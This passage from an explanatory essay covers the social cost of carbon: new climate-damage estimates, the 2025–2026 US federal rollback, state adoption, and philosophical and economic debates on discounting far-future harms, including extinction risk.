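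New evidence on damage poses the biggest challenge. Earlier studies mostly compared a country's output in its warmer and cooler years, and implied that a permanent 1°C of warming would reduce world output by 1–3%. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, used natural swings in global temperature and estimated the loss at over 20%. They argue that their estimate is higher because droughts, storms and extreme rain depend on ocean temperatures and moisture across the globe, which a single country's temperature readings hardly capture.

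With a 2% rate of time preference, Bilal and Känzig estimate a social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne (95% confidence interval $399 to $2,015). The same model gives $149 with damage estimates based on local temperature. Changing the damage evidence therefore multiplied the result by about eight, while lowering the discount rate to about 1% would roughly double it again. Bilal and Känzig report values above $370 at any plausible discount rate.

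In a November 2024 draft, Bilal and Känzig put the loss from 1°C of warming at 12% of output and the social cost of carbon at $1,367 per tonne. Their estimate of the output loss has since nearly doubled while the cost per tonne has fallen slightly, so the cost also depends on how they convert one into the other.

Critics doubt that the data can support so large an effect. In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, Pielke describes a 2026 re-analysis in which the $1,200 disappears when local temperatures replace the global average, and argues that a few unusual observations drive results of this kind. Bilal and Känzig themselves report that the effect depends on which temperature is used, but this does not settle which is the right one. They also say that no particular year drives their result and that it holds in several shorter periods. But there is only one planet to observe, and their estimate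 implies that world output per person would be more than 20% higher today had there been no warming since 1960, which is hard to accept on the strength of one method.

The discount rate thus explains most of the spread among models that assume moderate damage. If Bilal and Känzig are even roughly right, the size of the damage matters more than the rate. Their result would also change the argument over whether to count only domestic harm. They find that harm to the United States alone exceeds the average cost of cutting emissions, roughly $80 a tonne, so emission cuts would pass a benefit-cost test that counted only Americans.

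### The federal withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154. It disbanded the Interagency Working Group again, withdrew the group's guidance and directed the EPA to consider eliminating the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. The EPA withdrew its 2023 report in March.

In May the White House budget office went further than the first Trump administration had. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025), then acting head of the office that reviews federal regulations, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly requires. If a court ruling obliges agencies to count tonnes of emissions, they should not put a dollar value on them. Clark expected "few to none" of the cases to still need a dollar value. In any that do, agencies are to return to the 2003 guidance that had produced the $1 to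 $7 range.

Clark's reason is uncertainty. The memo lists eight unknowns, including future growth, population, technology, the right discount rate and even whether human emissions are changing the climate. Clark argues that presenting such uncertain dollar figures beside firmer ones would mislead the public and lead to bad decisions. This is partly fair, because estimates ranging from $1 to more than $1,200 could be used to justify or reject almost any regulation, and a single headline number doesn't show that range.

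But leaving the damage out values it at zero, as the EPA had acknowledged about the harms missing from its own models. Zero is far less defensible than the estimates the memo rejects, because only 1.6% of the published estimates that Tol collected imply that emissions bring a net benefit. The Ninth Circuit had rejected the same uncertainty argument in the fuel economy case. Clark responds to such rulings that the Supreme Court has never required a dollar value, and that agencies facing an appeals court precedent should ask the Justice Department whether they may decline to follow it. Uncertainty is a better reason to publish a range, or to report how high the cost per tonne would have to be to reverse a decision, than to leave the damage out.

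In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. It rescinded this endangerment finding and the vehicle standards in February 2026, mainly on the ground that the Clean Air Act does not authorise such standards. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claims savings of over $1.3 trillion between 2027 and 2055, mostly from cheaper vehicles.

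The fact sheet leaves out the costs. In *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report that the rule itself lists almost $1.5 trillion in costs, largely for extra fuel, repairs and insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the EPA's four scenarios at a 3% discount rate range from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion, depending mainly on fuel prices and how many years of fuel costs the agency counted. None of the scenarios includes a dollar value for climate damage or for the health effects of dirtier air, although the EPA had valued both when it set the standards in 2024.

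The EPA expects the repeal to add greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 8,300 million tonnes of CO2. A rough calculation can use a constant value per tonne, because the yearly rise in that value and the discounting of later years largely offset each other. The damage comes to about $58 billion at $7 a tonne, $420 billion at $51 and $1.6 trillion at $190. In the most favourable scenario, the repeal has a net benefit at $51 but not at $190, and it breaks even at about $111.

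### Use outside the federal government

The federal withdrawal did not bind the states. Prest counts at least 15 that have used the social cost of carbon. Colorado and Minnesota apply it when electricity companies plan new power stations, and New York and Illinois have used it to set payments to nuclear plants. More than half of the states he counts act under a binding statute, which a new governor can't cancel alone.

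Almost all states that use a social cost of carbon take their values from federal work instead of building their own models. New York adopted the EPA's 2023 estimates in April 2025, a month after the EPA withdrew them, and Connecticut has proposed to follow. Canada and Germany have also adopted the EPA's method, in some cases with changes.

States that depart from the federal values mostly choose a lower discount rate or set a minimum value by law. Washington State uses the EPA's 1.5% rate when it compares the lifetime costs of public buildings. At that rate, a tonne emitted in 2026 costs $365, compared with $215 at the EPA's central rate of 2%.

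## What the dispute shows about valuing the far future

A half-point change in the discount rate affects the present value of losses centuries away even more than it affects the social cost of carbon. Lowering the rate from 2% to 1.5% multiplies the present value of a loss 500 years away by about 12, and of a loss 1,000 years away by about 136. Philosophers and economists therefore use climate discounting as a model case for other choices with benefits centuries ahead, such as storing nuclear waste safely or reducing the risk of human extinction. Few other public decisions have such long-lasting effects and also come with a published calculation in which anyone can change one assumption and see the result.

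### One death against a billion

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument against discounting the far future. In "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he considered nuclear waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. At a discount rate of 5%, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

At a 5% discount rate, the claim that one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in year 500 is correct, and even understated, because the two dates are 499 years apart and 1.05⁴⁹⁹ is about 37 billion. Parfit's earlier essay *The Further Future* (1983) made the same claim for 400 years, which is wrong because the ratio is then only about 285 million and takes roughly 425 years to reach a billion. The error doesn't affect the moral point, since 285 million deaths are no more trivial than a billion.

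Parfit held that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later, the fact that the child was not yet born does not excuse them. In a 1992 essay, he and the economist Tyler Cowen imagined a 21-year-old who must die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert.

Parfit accepted that later effects are often harder to predict, but thought an analyst should count that uncertainty directly. If radiation escapes in 400 years, it may kill fewer people because somebody may have found a remedy by then. That possibility lowers the expected number of deaths, but it gives no reason to care less about each death that does occur.

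His example counts against applying a single 5% rate to everything, but the main climate models no longer treat deaths that way. GIVE, the model behind the $185 estimate, raises the dollar value of a death in line with income, which cancels most of the discounting that comes from growth. With the EPA's values and growth of 1.45% a year, the weight on a death falls by about 0.55% for each year it lies in the future (0.2% + 1.24 × 1.45% − 1.45%). If that growth continued for 500 years, one death now would count as much as about 15 deaths then.

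### Nordhaus's wrinkle

A near-zero rate has strange results too. In his 2007 review of Stern, Nordhaus imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will cut world consumption by 0.1% forever, starting in 2200. Under Stern's assumptions, people today should give up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it. In Nordhaus's figures, average consumption would drop from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year so that people after 2200 could have $130,000 a year instead of $129,870.

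With Stern's η of 1, losing 0.1% of consumption hurts a rich person as much as a poor one, so economic growth doesn't affect the weight given to later losses. Only pure time preference reduces it. At a time preference rate of 0.1% a year, all the years after 2200 together carry about as much weight as 824 present years. Losing 0.1% of consumption in each of them reduces wellbeing by a total of 0.82, on a scale where giving up a share x of this year's consumption reduces it by −ln(1 − x). The two losses are equal when x is 56%, so preventing the later losses would justify giving up as much as 56% of this year's consumption.

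To show what the answer depends on, each row below uses the same method but changes only one of Stern's assumptions, with growth of 1.3% a year continuing after 2200.

| Assumption changed | Largest sacrifice worth making, as a share of one year's consumption |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| The loss stops in 2300 | 7.5% |
| η is 2 instead of 1 | 0.5% |
| Pure time preference is 1.5% instead of 0.1% | 0.4% |

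Nordhaus's example is therefore a weaker objection to a near-zero ρ than it seems. Someone who gives every generation equal weight can avoid the 56% figure by holding, as Dasgupta did, that an extra dollar does much less good to people who are 13 times as rich. The example also depends on the loss lasting almost indefinitely, since half of the total comes from years after about 2890.

A more general version of the worry comes from a 1964 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans and colleagues, cited in *How Should We Value the Future?* (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025). If investment always earns a positive return and time never ends, a ρ of zero can imply that society should keep putting off consumption for the sake of later generations. Critics object to the assumption that time never ends, but Kemp and Van Doren think the risk of excessive sacrifice remains without it. They find high values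 of ρ no easier to defend, because at 1.5% a person's wellbeing 300 years from now counts for only about 1% of ours.

### Favouring nearer generations

People might be entitled to refuse a huge sacrifice even if later lives matter just as much as their own. Most of us think parents may spend money on their own child that would do more good for a stranger. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves distinguishes what people must do from which outcome is best. The economist Kenneth Arrow defended positive pure time preference on the grounds that people may refuse such sacrifices. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta* (delta is his symbol for ρ), Mogensen also argues that partiality between generations can justify it. He suggests that moral philosophers agree so widely on a zero rate because they have neglected reasons for partiality.

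Partiality towards closer generations is the best defence of pure time preference, because people endorse this kind of favouritism in the rest of their lives. But it doesn't support a constant yearly rate. Most people care more about their grandchildren than about people in 2300, but people in 2300 and people in 2400 are equally strangers to them. A constant rate of 1.5% a year would still give people in 2400 less than a quarter of the weight of people in 2300. Partiality fits a rate that is high for two or three generations and then falls close to zero.

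Partiality towards those closer to us excuses some choices better than others. A parent may buy a child a present instead of giving to charity, but may not dump the family's rubbish in a stranger's garden. Emitting CO2 seems more like dumping rubbish, so partiality is a better reason for refusing to pay to protect future people from a natural disaster than for continuing to emit.

Parfit's non-identity problem complicates the claim that climate policy can harm people in the far future. A large change in policy alters whom people marry and when they have children. After a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Parfit still thought it worse for people with worse lives to exist instead of the same number of people with better ones. The social cost of carbon reflects a similar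 judgement, because it compares total losses regardless of who bears them.

### When nobody knows the right rate

Part of the dispute is about facts that nobody can know yet, such as the future return on capital. New technology might make investment far more productive a century from now, or growth might be slower than expected. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that under this uncertainty an analyst should average the discount factors, which are the present values of a future dollar, instead of the rates.

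Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% and will never change. A dollar a hundred years away is worth 37 cents today at 1% and 0.8 cents at 5%. The average is 18.9 cents, which corresponds to a single effective rate of about 1.7%. Using the average rate of 3% would give only 5.2 cents. Over 500 years, the average value is about a third of a cent and the effective rate is 1.1%. The effective rate falls over longer periods because compounding at 5% reduces the dollar to almost nothing, so nearly all of the average value comes from the 1% case.

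The higher rate makes little difference to the effective rate over a century, which is again about 1.7% in a National Academies example with rates of 1% and 7%. But the lowest rate matters a great deal. Adding a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 0% rate to the example above raises the value of a dollar in 100 years by only 4%, but nearly quadruples the value of a dollar in 500 years. The value of very distant benefits can therefore depend on an unlikely case about which there is hardly any evidence.

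Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value*, reached the opposite conclusion with an equally natural method. He compared the average future value of a project with that of investing the same money in the capital market. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1% and to $131.50 at 5%. The average is $67.10, so a project must earn 4.3% a year to match it. Over longer periods, this required return rises towards the highest possible interest rate.

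| Years ahead | Effective rate, averaging present values (Weitzman) | Present value of $100 | Effective rate, averaging future values (Gollier) | Present value of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | $97.12 | 3.0% | $97.09 |
| 100 | 1.7% | $18.87 | 4.3% | $1.49 |
| 500 | 1.1% | $0.35 | 4.9% | Less than a millionth of a cent |

Gollier pointed out that the methods differ in who bears the risk. Averaging future values leaves the risk with the future generation, which may end up with very little, whereas averaging present values leaves it with the present generation, which must invest however much turns out to be needed to guarantee a fixed sum later. He thought both methods were arbitrary because neither accounted for people's preferences.

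Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* by also counting how much an extra dollar is worth to people in each case. In the simplest version, with an η of 1, people after a century are about 49 times as rich in the 5% world as in the 1% world, so an extra dollar does them about one forty-ninth as much good. Gollier's average should therefore weight the 1% world at 98% and the 5% world at 2%, instead of equally. The average future value then falls from $67.10 to $5.30, and the effective rate is 1.7%, the same as in Weitzman's calculation. Other values of η change the effective rate, but the two methods still agree and the rate still declines towards the lowest possible one.

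The effective discount rate declines over time only if uncertainty about the rate persists. The National Academies note that if the rate varied independently from year to year, high and low years would offset each other and the effective rate would stay constant. Gollier and Weitzman assume that the rate, once known, is permanent. They also consider only small investments that pay out in money, so their result is a good reason to use a declining rate for climate damage but gives little guidance on how to value whole lives.

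### A small loss and the end of humanity

A single contested number can decide the answer even when everyone accepts the same facts, and this lesson of the climate dispute also applies to much longer spans. In Nordhaus's example, changing ρ alone changed the acceptable sacrifice about 150-fold. The comparison with climate is weaker when the benefit is human survival.

Greaves sets out the formula that most of the discounting literature uses for the total value of the future. In yearly steps, it is

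V = the sum over all years of Δ(t) × N(t) × u(c(t))

Here N(t) is the number of people alive in year t, c(t) is their consumption, u converts consumption into wellbeing, and Δ(t) is the weight on that year. The social cost of carbon measures how V changes when one more tonne slightly lowers c, usually in the years up to 2300. Analysts take N as given. Extinction reduces N to zero in every later year, so valuing it requires a view on how bad it is if people who could have lived never exist. Choosing a discount rate does not settle that question, which Greaves leaves outside her survey.

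The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit* describes his comparison of three outcomes, which are peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the death of everyone would also prevent all future generations. Someone who thinks that only harm to existing people matters would disagree, even with a pure time preference of zero.

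Economic growth is a reason to give less weight to richer people's dollars, but not to their lives, since a life doesn't become less worth living as incomes rise. A person who discounts climate damage at 4% entirely because of growth should therefore not discount future lives at all. In *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?*, Tarsney (2017) doubts that a discount rate is suitable even for climate policy. He argues that time is a poor proxy for growth over such long and uncertain periods, and that the ethical arguments for pure time preference don't justify a discount rate either.

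Some comparisons don't depend on the discount rate. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord looks for conclusions that hold whatever a person thinks about pure time preference. Suppose one disaster would end humanity in 2200 and another would permanently lower everyone's wellbeing by 1% from the same year. If future wellbeing is positive and population is otherwise the same, extinction is 100 times as bad at any rate that gives a finite total, because discounting reduces both losses by the same proportion.

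### Replacing time preference with a hazard rate

The philosophers Ord and Greaves hold that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs. But a benefit is worth less in expectation if there may be nobody to receive it. On this view, an analyst should replace pure time preference with a hazard rate, the yearly probability that the people who would benefit will not exist. Stern's 0.1% was a hazard rate.

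If humanity faces a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, it has a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 61% chance of surviving 500 years, and an expected duration of 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 years. Evidence about wars, pandemics or asteroids can be used to check an estimate of extinction risk, but not a rate of pure time preference. If Nordhaus's 1.5% were an annual extinction risk, humanity could expect to last only 67 years.

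Uncertainty has the same effect here as in Weitzman's calculation. If the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year, the expected duration is 100 years in one case and 10,000 in the other, or 5,050 on average. The average hazard of 0.505% would give only 198 years.

The risk of extinction can also affect market interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that real rates would rise if investors expected advanced AI to bring either very rapid growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. With the EPA's parameter values, growth of 10% a year would imply a discount rate of 12.6%. Either expectation would lower a social cost of carbon based on market rates, but higher rates caused by fear of extinction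 would be a perverse reason to spend less on preventing it.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, finds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that preventing extinction can justify substantial spending even if future generations are given no weight, provided the spending reduces the risk. If people value their own lives at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's US output per person.

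How much later generations add to the value of preventing extinction this year depends on how the risk changes afterwards. If the annual extinction risk stays at 0.1%, eliminating this year's risk raises humanity's expected survival by 0.1% of 1,000 years, or one year. The gain is still one year if the constant risk is ten times as high, because there is more risk to remove but a shorter future to protect. If the risk instead stays at 0.1% for a century and then falls to 0.01%, expected survival is about 9,100 years and the gain is about nine years. A very large value for preventing extinction therefore requires both a pure time preference of zero and a future in which humanity becomes much safer than it is now.
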